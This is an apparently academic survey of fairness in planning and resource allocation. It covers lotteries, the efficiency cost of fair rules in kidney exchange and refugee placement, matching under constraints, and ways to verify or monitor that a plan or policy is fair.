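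The example depends on enormous differences in value, and Cohen and colleagues show that limiting them restores a guarantee. Suppose the couriers agree on values, and the best parcel is worth at most Γ times as much per unit of size as the worst. The planner gives each valuable parcel to the courier with the least valuable load among those with room. Each courier's load is then worth at least 1/Γ of any load that fits, after removing one parcel, so the guarantee is 25% when Γ is 4. Giving the planner 50% more capacity than the fairness test assumes raises the guarantee to 37.5%. But no fixed amount of extra capacity helps if Γ has no limit.

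Forecasts can help too, if they predict value and size together. The planner makes a fair plan for the predicted parcels and reserves space for them. If the forecast is wrong, envy increases by at most the total value of the mispredicted parcels. Most companies have past orders to forecast from, and their customers are not trying to defeat the planner, so these impossibility results are a poor guide to a typical day, though they do rule out promising a fair result for every possible day.

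### Is a coin toss fair?

A lottery is another way to treat people equally, even when there is only one good. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe a hospital with one kidney and two patients who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should hold a fair lottery.

That judgement conflicts with Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which uses standard axioms of rational choice to derive that social value is a sum of individual values. The economist Peter Diamond raised the conflict in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

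| | Heads | Tails | Ann's chance | Ben's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the kidney to Ann | Ann gets it | Ann gets it | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | Ann gets it | Ben gets it | ½ | ½ |

It is equally good for Ann or Ben to get the kidney. One option is to give it to Ann, and the other is to toss a coin and give it to Ann on heads or Ben on tails. If the coin lands heads, the two options have the same result, and if it lands tails, their results are equally good. A principle called *State Dominance* holds that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however the world turns out. This implies that tossing the coin is no better than choosing Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a "fair shake".

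Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who act on behalf of others should follow "if anything, higher standards of rationality" than in their own affairs (quoted in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, 2023). The economist Amartya Sen answered that a higher standard of rationality need not include the disputed axiom. Harsanyi seems to assume that rationality forbids caring about how chances are distributed, which Diamond denied.

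Broome responds by describing the outcomes more fully. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair lottery" differs from "Ann gets the kidney because the hospital chose her", and if the first is better, State Dominance no longer makes the two options equal. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but point out that someone still has to say how to redescribe the outcomes, and whether this is possible without contradiction. Redescription also risks emptying the principle of content, since one could escape any conflict with it by adding something to the outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson's own explanation is that a 50% chance of a kidney can be worth more than half as much as a kidney. If a chance p is worth √p, for example, the coin toss provides about 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42 units of value, while choosing Ann provides 1.

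### Before and after the draw

A lottery can be fair *ex ante*, before anyone knows the result, and still produce a very unequal distribution *ex post*, once the result is known. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) makes this point about Harsanyi's theory, in which an equal chance of occupying each social position does not prevent extreme inequality among the people who end up in those positions.

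Suppose two countries, A and B, can each receive at most one consignment of medicine. In the first option, both consignments travel on one ship, which has an even chance of arriving. In the second, a single consignment is certain to arrive, and a coin toss decides who gets it. In the third, a single consignment is again certain to arrive, but it always goes to A.

| | Possible results (A, B) | Smallest expected share | Expected smallest share | Average of the two |
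|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ship for both | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Coin toss | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest expected share, an ex ante measure, ranks the shared ship and the coin toss equally. The expected smallest share, an ex post measure, ranks the coin toss no higher than always choosing A. Fairness schemes also rank the coin toss no higher if the status function counts only goods received, because a policy's score is the average score of the histories it may produce. Averaging the two measures ranks all three options in the order many people would choose, but the modeller must decide how to weight them.

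*Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* summarizes the theoretical drawbacks of each approach. Ex ante measures relax the standard axioms of rationality for society, as Diamond did. Ex post measures can violate the Pareto principle by selecting an option that everyone expects to be worse for them. For example, if each country could have 0.4 of a consignment for certain, the expected smallest share would be 0.4, compared with 0 under the coin toss. That measure would therefore rank the certain split higher, even though both countries might prefer an even chance of a whole consignment.

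*Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) proposes a compromise. For each possible result, the method finds the equal share that would be just as good, then takes the expected value of those shares. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each as good as 0.3 for both countries, the shared ship scores 0.5, while the coin toss and always choosing A both score 0.3. The method captures the advantage of sharing a risk, but it does not support Diamond's preference for the coin toss.

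With several goods, a planner can secure some fairness both before and after the draw by choosing at random between balanced allocations. Suppose Ann and Ben inherit a car worth 10 and two bicycles worth 1 each. If they toss a coin for the car and the loser gets both bicycles, each has an expected value of 6 and neither envies the other before the toss. Afterwards, the allocation is EFX whoever wins. Tossing a separate coin for each item also gives both an expected value of 6, but one time in four, the same person gets everything.

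Holding a separate draw for each good does even worse over long periods. Neoh and Teh discuss the *Like* rule, which gives each arriving good to a random agent among those who want it. If agents report honestly, nobody envies another agent's expected share before the draws, but envy after the draws can grow without limit, even with two agents who value every good at 0 or 1.

### Keeping to the result

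If a coin toss was the fair way to choose between two people, tossing again after the coin has landed is unfair, as Bradley and Stefánsson explain in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (2025). Suppose heads gives the good to Ben and tails gives it to Gina. The coin lands heads, but the planner tosses again. If the planner would have accepted tails, Gina's overall chance was ½ + ¼ = ¾ and Ben's was only ¼. Giving Ben the good after the first toss respects the equal chances that both had at the start.

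People often don't reason this way. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) asked participants to divide lottery tickets between two equally deserving parties. For example, there are ten red and ten blue tickets, one of which will win, and household A already holds all the red ones. Most people give all the blue tickets to household B, so that each has a 50% chance. When they learn that the winning ticket is blue, most want to split the blue tickets equally, which gives A a 75% chance overall. This switch was the most common pattern in the experiment, and it did not fade with experience.

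When Andreoni and colleagues asked participants for complete plans beforehand, many chose equal chances at first and an equal split later. They seem to follow a rule of equalizing whatever chances remain, even though it gives A an advantage. The evidence suggests that people who switch in this way don't see it as a lapse to prevent. About 40% of participants strictly preferred to commit themselves in advance and about 30% preferred to stay flexible, but those who tended to switch were more likely to want flexibility.

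A planning program can make the same mistake by accident if it replans whenever conditions change and equalizes chances each time, because it will reopen draws that someone has already won. To prevent this, its state must record the result of each draw until the winner has received the good. Fairness by lottery is therefore non-Markovian as well, since the right action after a draw depends on the chances people had before it.

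### Lotteries and turns

When similar goods keep arriving, taking turns gives a more even result than repeated lotteries. If all five customers were always at the counter, taking turns would give each exactly 20 of the 100 doughnuts. With a separate draw for each doughnut, each customer would also get 20 on average, but the standard deviation would be 4, so it would be normal for someone to end up with 16 or 24. However, separate draws don't require a record of who has received what.

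Strict turns can be wasteful or unfair in other ways. In the simulated shop, where each customer is absent 20% of the time, a rigid rota would waste about 20 doughnuts in 100. Serving whoever at the counter has had the fewest would waste almost none, since the counter is empty only about once in 3,000 steps. Turns can also be unfair when the goods differ. If two nurses alternate shifts and every second shift is at night, one of them works all the nights, so the planner has to track night shifts separately.

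The two methods work well together. A planner can give each item to the person who has received the fewest so far and draw lots to break ties. If everyone is always available, each person has an equal chance of going first, and their counts never differ by more than one. For the vaccines, the countries could toss a coin to decide which of them is A in the order A, B, B, A. None of this helps the two patients who need the same kidney, because the one who loses may not live until the next turn.

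## How much efficiency a fairness requirement costs

The *price of fairness* is the share of the best achievable total benefit that a planner gives up in order to be fair. If U* is the largest possible total and U_F is the total under the fair solution,

price of fairness = (U* − U_F) / U*.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis introduced this measure in *The Price of Fairness* (2011). Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm write in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange* (2014) that Caragiannis and colleagues defined an essentially identical concept in parallel. Some authors report the ratio U*/U_F instead, so a 25% loss appears as 4/3.

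Suppose one lorry supplies three villages. A and B are on the same road, so one trip serves both, while C is in the opposite direction. Each village's benefit is the fraction of trips that reach it.

| Rule | Trips to A and B | Trips to C | Benefits (A, B, C) | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | all | none | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 | 5/3 | 16.7% |
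| Maximin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 | 25% |

A modeller can also choose a compromise between the plain total and maximin by using *α-fairness*, which maximizes the sum of u^(1−α)/(1−α) over the parties' benefits u. Setting α to 0 gives the plain total, α close to 1 gives Nash welfare, and a very large α gives maximin. In the lorry example, the total benefit is 10% below its maximum when α is ½ and about 21% below when α is 2. These calculations don't determine which α to use. In *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) call the notion of a right objective "fairly nebulous".

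### The worst case

The 2011 bounds rest on two assumptions. The planner can mix solutions, for example by dividing its time between them, and every party would get the same benefit if the planner served that party alone as well as it could. With n parties, the price is then at most

- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin, and
- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness, which here means maximizing Nash welfare.

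| Parties | Maximin | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81.0% |

The maximin bound has a short proof. Benefits are scaled so that each party's maximum is 1, and S is the largest possible total, with uᵢ going to party i. The planner uses the largest-total solution for a fraction t of the time, which gives party i a benefit of t·uᵢ. It then raises each party to at least t by using that party's own best solution for t(1 − uᵢ) of the time. The fractions must add up to 1, so t + t(n − S) = 1 and t = 1/(n + 1 − S). Since each of the n parties can have at least t, the maximin total is at least n/(n + 1 − S). This lower bound is smallest as a share of S when S = (n + 1)/2, where the share is 4n/(n + 1)².

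The loss in the lorry example equals the bound for three parties. With nine villages, five on one road and four that each need a separate trip, the largest total is 5. Maximin divides the trips equally among the five destinations, so each village gets 1/5 and the total is 1.8, a loss of 64%. The loss grows with the number of parties because more of them can share a trip while more others can need separate trips, and a fair rule gives most of the trips to the second group.

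Without the assumptions, maximin can lose nearly all of the total benefit even with only two parties. If full service were worth 100 to one village and 1 to another in a different direction, maximin would send only one trip in 101 to the first. Each village would get about 0.99, and the total would fall from 100 to about 2. The loss can be just as large if the planner cannot mix solutions. Given a choice between (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0.01), maximin selects the last and loses 98% of the total. A coin toss between the other two would give each party an expected benefit of ½ without reducing the total.

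When goods are divisible, values are additive and everyone assigns the same total value to the full set of goods, the proportionally fair division, which maximizes Nash welfare, is envy-free. The upper bounds on efficiency loss under proportional fairness therefore also limit how much efficiency must be lost to achieve envy-freeness.

Suppose 100 agents share 100 indivisible goods. Ten specialists each value their own set of ten goods at 0.1 per good and the rest at nothing, while 90 generalists value every good at 0.01. Giving the specialists their sets produces a total value of 10. Under EF1, nobody can hold three goods, because every other generalist would then need at least two, which would take more than 100 goods. If anyone holds two, every other generalist needs at least one, which leaves at most ten goods for the specialists. If nobody holds two, the ten specialists again have at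 most ten goods between them. The total value is therefore at most 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, a loss of at least 81%.

Barman, Bhaskar and Shah proved in 2020 that the best EF1 allocation always achieves at least a constant times 1/√n of the largest total. Full envy-freeness can reduce the total further. Caragiannis and colleagues showed in 2009 that the largest total can exceed the best envy-free total by a factor proportional to n, even among problems that have an envy-free allocation.

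### Losses in kidney exchange

A kidney exchange lets patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. The US exchange run by the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) uses cycles of two or three patient-donor pairs, and chains that start with an altruistic donor. Roughly 60% of the patients in its pool are *highly sensitized*, which in this exchange means they are incompatible with at least 80% of donors. A program that maximizes total benefit may neglect these patients because they are hard to match.

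Dickerson and colleagues applied a strict priority rule to data from 73 UNOS match runs between October 2010 and August 2013. Matching as many highly sensitized patients as possible came first, and the total number of patients matched came second.

| Loss compared with the unconstrained match | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| UNOS's own points score | 2.76% | 19.04% |
| Patients matched, as a percentage | 4.09% | 33.33% |
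| Patients matched, as a number | 0.55 | 4 |

About half of the runs lost no efficiency, because a match with the highest score already included as many highly sensitized patients as possible. In the other runs, the percentage lost varied widely because the pool was small. A typical run matched about ten patients, so losing one or two meant losing roughly 10–20% of them.

Dickerson and colleagues prove that the price of fairness in very large pools is almost certainly no more than 2/33, or about 6%, and about 1.5% with the mix of blood types in the United States. The program can usually add a highly sensitized patient by rearranging the cycles, because a large pool has many alternative partners. The main exception is a rare pair, a type O patient with a type AB donor. The patient can accept only a type O kidney, and only a type AB patient can use the donor's kidney, so matching this pair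 means giving up one other match. In simulated pools of 10 to 500 pairs, the average loss was never much above 2%.

Most matches proposed by kidney exchange programs never lead to a transplant, for reasons that include illness and failed medical tests. Dickerson and colleagues tested the priority rule with some matches given a high chance of success and others a low one. In a few runs, the rule eliminated nearly all the expected transplants because it forced the program to include highly sensitized patients whose matches were very unlikely to succeed, in place of matches that probably would have succeeded.

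McElfresh and Dickerson (2017), in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, extend the theory to chains. In the large-pool model, altruistic donors never raise the upper bound on the efficiency lost to fairness, and no efficiency is lost once there is more than one altruistic donor for every eight patient-donor pairs. But they also construct pools where the same priority rule loses most of the possible transplants. Suppose an altruistic donor could either start a chain that reaches ten patients or give to one highly sensitized patient whose own donor matches nobody. The rule selects the single transplant, which is 90% fewer than the chain would provide.

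A moderate weight is safer. McElfresh and Dickerson show that if matching a highly sensitized patient counts as 1 + γ matches, the loss can reach γ/(1 + γ). It cannot go higher, because no matching's weighted score exceeds 1 + γ times its ordinary total. Counting these patients double limits the loss to 50%, which is still far more than most hospitals would accept.

McElfresh and Dickerson propose setting the limit directly, by adapting a rule from Hooker and Williams. For two groups with benefits u₁ and u₂, the original rule gives an outcome a score of

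- 2 × min(u₁, u₂) + Δ if the gap between the groups is at most Δ, and
- u₁ + u₂ otherwise.

With Δ = 2, the outcome (4, 4) scores 10, more than (3, 6) with 9 but less than (3, 8) with 11. An outcome's score is at least its total and at most Δ more, so the selected outcome's total is within Δ of the highest possible. The version for kidney exchange replaces the minimum with priority for the disadvantaged group. On data from a large exchange, it gave more reliable results than the earlier fairness rules.

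### Similar treatment for refugee families

In *Fair Online Resource Allocation*, En, Faenza and colleagues (2026) measured how much efficiency is lost under a different requirement, that similar people should have similar prospects. Their planner assigns each refugee family a lottery over host locations and maximizes expected employment. The expected outcomes of any two families in the same batch may differ by at most d/γ, where d measures how different the families are and γ sets how strict the rule is.

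One of their examples shows why a fairness requirement can reduce efficiency only slightly. Half of 5,000 refugees have a 70% chance of finding work in city 1 and 30% in city 2. For the other half, suppose the chances are 69% and 31%. Each city has 2,500 places. The most efficient plan sends everyone in the first group to city 1 and everyone in the second to city 2, for 2,525 expected jobs. Giving everyone an equal chance of each city produces 2,500. Compared with equal chances, the efficient plan raises total employment by 1% but lowers the second group's chance of work from 50% to 31%.

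En and colleagues tested the fairness rule on survey data from 3,674 refugee families in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia, using the six survey sites as destinations. A machine-learning model estimated each family's chance of employment at each site. If the planner knew all the arrivals in advance, the rule reduced expected employment by 0.2% at γ = 0.5, 1.2% at γ = 1, 8.5% at γ = 2 and 26.3% at γ = 4.

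When each family takes up one place, their theorem guarantees at best 3/16 of the unfair total at γ = 1, or about 19%, while the measured figure was almost 99%. To satisfy a stricter rule, the proof scales down everyone's chance of a place, which works in every possible problem but is rarely the best method. Real families also differ in where they would do well, so a planner can often improve one family's prospects without taking the best place from another. The estimates still depend on the employment model, because the surveys cover each family at only one site.

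### Paying for fairness that helps nobody

A fairness requirement sometimes lowers the total value without changing the outcome for the worse-off group. In another example from En and colleagues, 100 people of two types need places at two sites, which have 50 places each. A place at site 1 is worth 1 to anyone, and a place at site 2 is worth 0.5. The 50 people of type 1 also need another resource at site 1, such as a clinic appointment, but there are only ten appointments.

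Type 1 can therefore fill at most ten places at site 1. With the other 40 people at site 2, the average benefit for type 1 is 0.6, the highest possible. The best plan for type 2 puts 40 people at site 1 and ten at site 2, for an average of 0.9.

| | Type 1 average | Type 2 average | Total | Empty places at site 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two types must do equally well | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60 | 15 |
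| A difference of 0.3 is allowed | 0.6 | 0.9 | 75 | 0 |

The equal plan leaves 15 people of type 2 without a place while 15 places stay empty. This levelling down reduces the total by 20%.

En and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the distance d between two people to reflect differences in the resources they need. The types then count as 0.3 apart, and the better plan is allowed. But the same distance would also let a planner leave type 1 worse off by 0.3 when appointments are plentiful, just because these people need a clinic. Leximin handles the example without that drawback, because it secures 0.6 for type 1 and then gives type 2 as much as possible.

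### Empty seats in matching

A related conflict arises when schools, hospitals or nurseries rank their applicants. "Fairness" then means respecting these rankings, not equalizing benefits. *Compatible k-Relaxations of Fairness and Non-Wastefulness Under Hereditary Constraints* (Wakasugi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard requirements. A matching is *fair* if no applicant has *justified envy*, which means preferring another institution to their own when it has admitted someone it ranks below them. It is *non-wasteful* if no applicant could move to a place they prefer without breaking a capacity rule.

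If each institution has a fixed number of places, some matching always satisfies both. The conflict appears under more complicated rules. In Japan, for example, a nursery needs one teacher for every three children under age one, but only one for every 20 three-year-olds. Such rules are *hereditary*, meaning an acceptable matching stays acceptable if some children leave.

Suppose two nurseries, North and South, share a teacher who can look after one more child at either. Mia prefers North and Noah prefers South, but North ranks Noah higher and South ranks Mia higher.

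| Who gets the place | Objection |
|---|---|
| Mia at North | Noah has no place, and North ranks him higher |
| Noah at South | Mia has no place, and South ranks her higher |
| Noah at North | Noah could move to South, which he prefers |
| Mia at South | Mia could move to North, which she prefers |
| Nobody | The place is unused |

There may be no matching of students to seats that is both fair and non-wasteful. Wakasugi and colleagues relax both requirements using a single number, k. At most k others may have justified envy towards any student, and a seat that someone wants may stay empty only if filling it would cause more than k others to object. For every k, a matching that meets both conditions exists, and an algorithm can find one in polynomial time. Tightening either condition by one step can make them incompatible.

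At k = 0, Noah can take the place at North but not the one he prefers at South, because Mia would object. At k = 1, one objection is no longer enough to stop him, so he can go to South despite Mia's envy. The choice of k determines whether the planner sacrifices Noah's preference or Mia's priority. In experiments by Wakasugi and colleagues, even small values of k gave what they consider a favourable balance.

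### Efficiency, comfort and fairness without a central planner

Nikolíc, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, study agents that coordinate without a central planner. Each agent has a list of possible plans, such as times to run household appliances, and each plan has a discomfort cost. The agents try to minimize

γG + βL + αU,

where G is the inefficiency of the combined plans, L is the average discomfort and U is the standard deviation of discomfort, which measures unfairness. The weights add up to 1. In the tests, G measured how unevenly demand was spread, for example over the hours of the day or over bicycle stations.

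Adding fairness requires little extra computation. The agents are arranged in a tree and already pass the sum of their discomfort costs along it. If they also pass the sum of the squares, then

U = √(sum of squares/N − (sum/N)²),

where N is the number of agents, so nobody needs a list of individual costs.

Nikolíc and colleagues tried 5,151 combinations of weights on household electricity data, bicycle trip records and simulated agents. All three measures settled within 35 rounds of messages. Optimizing efficiency alone spread discomfort unevenly among agents, while optimizing fairness spread it more evenly and preserved much of the efficiency. They do not give the loss of efficiency as a percentage, so their results cannot be compared directly with those for kidneys or refugees. Their account of the cyclists is also inconsistent. In the results section they describe discomfort among the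 cyclists as even from the start, but in the conclusion they present the cyclists as a prominent case of a few people bearing too much.

Like the gap and the Gini index, the standard deviation can improve through levelling down. In the electricity data, a household's usual schedule has a discomfort of 0 and the nine alternatives are between 0.93 and 0.99, so moving every household to an alternative would look almost perfectly fair. Only the weight on average discomfort discourages this, and the main test of convergence set that weight to zero.

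For the cyclists, only 17 of the 5,151 results were Pareto efficient on the three measures. Every result from a combination of positive weights would have been Pareto efficient if the agents had found the true minimum. Many of the inefficient results must therefore come from an imperfect search, which can waste benefits whether or not the aim includes fairness.

### The cost of finding a fair plan

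The price of fairness compares the most efficient fair solution with the most efficient solution overall. A program that runs out of time or lacks information may find neither. Its total efficiency loss is then the unavoidable loss from requiring fairness plus the gap between the best fair solution and the one it found.

The refugee study makes it possible to separate them. In practice, families arrive in batches and the planner doesn't know who will come next. The table compares fair and unfair planners that have the same information.

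| Strictness γ | Loss if all arrivals are known | Loss if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 26.3% | 24.7% |

At γ = 0.5, almost all of the 7.3% loss comes from the difficulty of planning fairly without knowing the future. The tests used only 50 batches. In simulations with up to 1,000 batches, the fair algorithm's total came close to that of a fair planner with full information. Much of this loss should therefore disappear in a programme that runs long enough.

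A fairness requirement can also make the matching problem harder to solve. UNOS uses a solver that generates promising cycles as it needs them, because the full list is too long to store. Testing whether a new cycle is worth adding normally takes a quick search. Dickerson and colleagues explain that a requirement on the whole matching, such as a minimum number of highly sensitized patients, breaks the structure that the quick search relies on, so each test involves solving an integer program. Giving these patients extra weight avoids this problem because it only changes the solver's input values. An exchange may therefore prefer weights for computational reasons, even if its doctors would rather set a minimum.

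Averages can hide this loss. Pozanco and Borrajo's comparison of plan costs, for example, left out the problems their compilation could not solve. A sound comparison would report how many problems each method solved within the time limit, and the loss on the problems both solved.

### Is "price" the right word?

Calling the loss a "price" suggests that someone owned the larger total and had to give part of it up. Suppose a contract entitles village C to half of the lorry's trips. The plan that never sends the lorry there would breach the contract, so its larger total was never available. Similarly, an employer who stops making staff work illegal hours loses output, but that loss gives the employer no reason to complain.

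The figure is still useful before anyone signs the contract, because a council deciding whether to promise C half of the trips should know that the promise reduces total deliveries by a quarter. Once C has a claim to those trips, the appropriate baseline is the best plan that respects the claim, and the efficiency loss relative to that baseline is zero.

For kidney exchange, "price" seems the right word. Neither rule clearly violates anyone's rights, and Dickerson and colleagues say the most contentious fairness question in the field is whether to prioritize highly sensitized patients at all. The loss also falls on particular people. An average of 0.55 fewer matches per run adds up to about 40 over the 73 runs, although many of those matches would have failed before surgery.

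The efficiency loss also depends on what the total counts. For the same matchings, the loss was 2.76% measured in UNOS's points but 4.09% measured in matched patients, because a committee of doctors and policymakers had given some matches more points than others. If the points already include a bonus for hard-to-match patients, the baseline already accounts for some fairness, so the measured loss is lower.

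Maximizing efficiency can also make a plan less fair, though researchers report this loss less often. Moving from the maximin plan to the most efficient one raises the lorry's total from 1.5 to 2, a gain of a third, but leaves village C with nothing.

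## Proving that a plan or policy is fair

Someone who says that a planning system is fair may be making any of four claims, and each needs a different kind of proof.

| Claim | How to prove it |
|---|---|
| This plan meets the fairness requirement | Simulate the plan and count |
| Every plan that this method returns meets it | Prove a theorem about the method |
| This policy meets it on average, or with a stated probability | Analyse a probabilistic model |
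| This running system never breaks it | Monitor the system and correct its decisions |

### One rule worked through

Take the rule that no warehouse robot may ever lead another by more than two jobs. If b, g and o are the numbers of jobs that the blue, green and orange robots have done so far, the rule in temporal logic is

G (max(b, g, o) − min(b, g, o) ≤ 2),

where G means "always". The order of the jobs matters as well as the final shares. If the blue robot does the first three jobs, it breaks the rule at the third, even if the day ends with a (3, 3, 2) division. If the robots take turns, they reach the same division without anyone leading by more than one.

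To check the rule, a program has to add the three counters to the state. With at most eight jobs done, the counters can take 165 combinations, of which 48 satisfy the limit. There are 2⁸ = 256 combinations of finished and unfinished jobs, and adding the counters raises this to 4,096. The robots' positions and hammers multiply that number again.

Checking this rule takes less memory than storing full job counts. A program can store how many more jobs each robot has done than the robot with the fewest, plus a flag for whether the rule has been broken.

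| Jobs | Robots | Combinations of full counts | States needed for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 165 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 53,130 | 212 |
| 50 | 10 | about 75 billion | 58,026 |

The last column does not depend on the number of jobs, so 20 states are enough to check three robots however long they run. This is possible because the rule stays broken once the lead exceeds two, so the program no longer has to track the lead. By Alamdari and colleagues' theorem, a program that had to report whether the lead is *currently* within two would need unlimited memory, since a robot could fall a thousand jobs behind and then catch up.

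### Checking a plan, or the planner

A plan validator checks that a proposed plan is valid by executing it step by step in the model. If the model includes counters and a fairness rule, the validator can check fairness in the same pass. For eight jobs, that means comparing three numbers eight times.

*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) explains that this approach is appealing because a validator should be a much simpler program than a planner, which makes it easier to inspect and less likely to contain mistakes. But adding time to the planning language makes validators complicated again. Suppose the blue robot has done two jobs and the orange one none, and both finish a job at the same instant. The lead stays at two if the validator counts both jobs together, but if it counts the blue robot's job first, the lead is briefly three and the plan fails.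 The paper therefore defines the exact meaning of the temporal part of PDDL 2.1 in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and proves that its validator follows that definition.

A proof about the method covers plans it has not produced yet. Pozanco and Borrajo's soundness theorem for their compilation is one such proof, but it covers only the translation on paper, so an error in the planner's code could still produce a bad plan. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020) reported that nobody had fully verified a mainstream planner. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) attempts to build a verified planner. For most companies, validating each plan takes less work and is almost as good. Its main gap is that when the planner returns no plan, the validator has nothing to check and cannot show whether a fair plan exists.

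A modeller can also use a planner to prove that *every* plan obeys a rule. The modeller adds breaking the rule as a goal, such as "some robot has led another by three jobs", alongside the original goals. If the planner finds a plan that achieves them all, that plan is a counterexample. If it proves that no such plan exists, every valid plan obeys the rule.

### Rules for robots that plan separately

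*Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS* (Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz, 2017) applies this idea to agents that each make their own plan. A *social law* restricts what the agents may do so that they can plan alone without interfering with one another. In the paper's main example, technicians share tools to repair machines. The law requires them to return tools to the toolbox, finish the day without a tool, and hold only one tool at a time. Without the last rule, two technicians could each hold a tool that the other needs and wait forever.

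To test a law, their program builds an ordinary planning task with several copies of every fact. Each agent has a copy that records what would be true if it had acted alone, and a global copy records what is actually true. A solution to the task consists of a plan for each agent that works in its own copy, and an order of execution in which some action fails in the global copy or an agent waits forever. Karpas and colleagues prove that, if every agent can reach its goal alone, the task is unsolvable exactly when the law prevents all such failures.

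The counterexamples were useful for writing laws. The researchers went through ten versions for a delivery problem with shared trucks. In one, a driver waited for a truck that never came back. In another, a driver could not leave a truck because a colleague had loaded packages onto it.

Finding a failure was usually much faster than proving that there was none. Without a law, the ordinary planner FF found a failure in each of the 11 technician problems within 0.02 seconds. With the law, FF took up to 28 minutes to prove that no failure was possible. On 20 delivery problems with the final law, FF finished four proofs within the 30-minute limit, and a planner designed to detect unsolvable tasks finished 16. Each proof covers only one set of drivers, trucks and packages.

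These proofs show that agents do not obstruct one another, but not that they share the work fairly. A modeller could adapt the method by counting a lead of three jobs as a failure, but should keep the test for endless waiting. Suppose a law makes a robot wait whenever its next job would give it a lead of three. The blue and green robots have done three jobs each, the orange robot has done one, and the only job left requires a hammer. The blue and green robots hold the only two hammers and must wait for the orange robot to do another job, which it cannot do without a hammer. The job is never done, even though no robot ever gets three jobs ahead.

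### Probabilities and averages

A *probabilistic model checker* takes a model of a system that involves chance and calculates the probability that a formula holds, or the expected value of some quantity. It works through the model's states instead of running simulations. Suppose a dispatcher gives each of the eight jobs to one of the three robots at random, ignoring routes and hammers. Following the probabilities through the 20 states gives these results:

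| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected number of jobs for each robot | 8/3 |
| Probability that the final counts differ by at most two | 44.8% |
| Probability that no robot ever leads by more than two | 27.7% |

The policy is equal in expectation, but it breaks the two-job rule on nearly three days in four. A company that advertises a "provably fair" dispatcher could mean any of these three rows.

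When agents have their own aims, a fair policy is of little use if some of them would do better by ignoring it. In *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022) extend the model checker PRISM-games to look for fair *equilibria*, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. They call the equilibrium with the smallest gap in expected utility between agents socially fair. In their example, three cars meet at a junction, and car 2's path crosses the paths of the other two. A car gets 5 for driving on safely, −5 for giving way, and a very large penalty for crashing.

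| Equilibrium | Expected utilities | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 5, −5, 5 | 5 |
| Smallest gap, with a shared signal | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Smallest gap, without a signal | −9.25, −9.93, −9.32 | −28.5 |

The shared signal works like a traffic light, directing car 2 to give way half the time and the other two cars to give way the other half. Without the signal, the equilibrium with the smallest gap leaves every car worse off than the worst-off car in the first row. This is another case of levelling down, which a proof that the gap is as small as possible does not rule out.

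The fairer equilibrium also took longer to compute. With eight players, such as cars, that each have two actions, finding the signal-based equilibrium with the highest total utility took 0.3 seconds, while the search for the one with the smallest gap between utilities exceeded the 30-minute limit. The difference may be due more to the formulation than to fairness. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define the largest and smallest utilities with "if-then" conditions, which ordinary linear-programming solvers do not accept. For a one-round game like this, a modeller could instead use a linear program that minimizes the difference between two variables, one at least as large as every utility and the other no larger than any of them.

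### Monitoring a system that nobody can model

A company that bought its dispatcher from someone else may have no model of it, but can still attach a *runtime monitor*, a program that checks decisions as they happen. The 20-state program is a monitor for the two-job rule, and its results are exact. Other requirements concern underlying probabilities, such as whether a bank is equally likely to lend to members of two groups. A monitor can only estimate these probabilities from the decisions so far.

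*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that output an interval after each observation, with a guaranteed probability that the interval contains the true fairness value. The guarantee assumes that the system is a Markov chain, so the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and do not change over time. If the monitor cannot observe the whole state, the system must also have been running long enough to settle into a stable pattern, and the user needs a bound on how quickly it settles. In tests on lending and college admissions, each update took less than a millisecond.

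The guarantee comes in two strengths. A *pointwise sound* monitor with 95% confidence has at least a 95% chance of being right at any given moment, but may well be wrong at some point over thousands of decisions. A *uniformly sound* monitor with the same confidence has at least a 95% chance of never being wrong. Someone who intends to file a complaint the first time the monitor reports bias needs the uniform version, which gives wider intervals.

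Both versions need data. If decisions are independent, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, requires 185 observations to estimate a single probability to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. At eight jobs a day, the warehouse would need more than three weeks to collect them.

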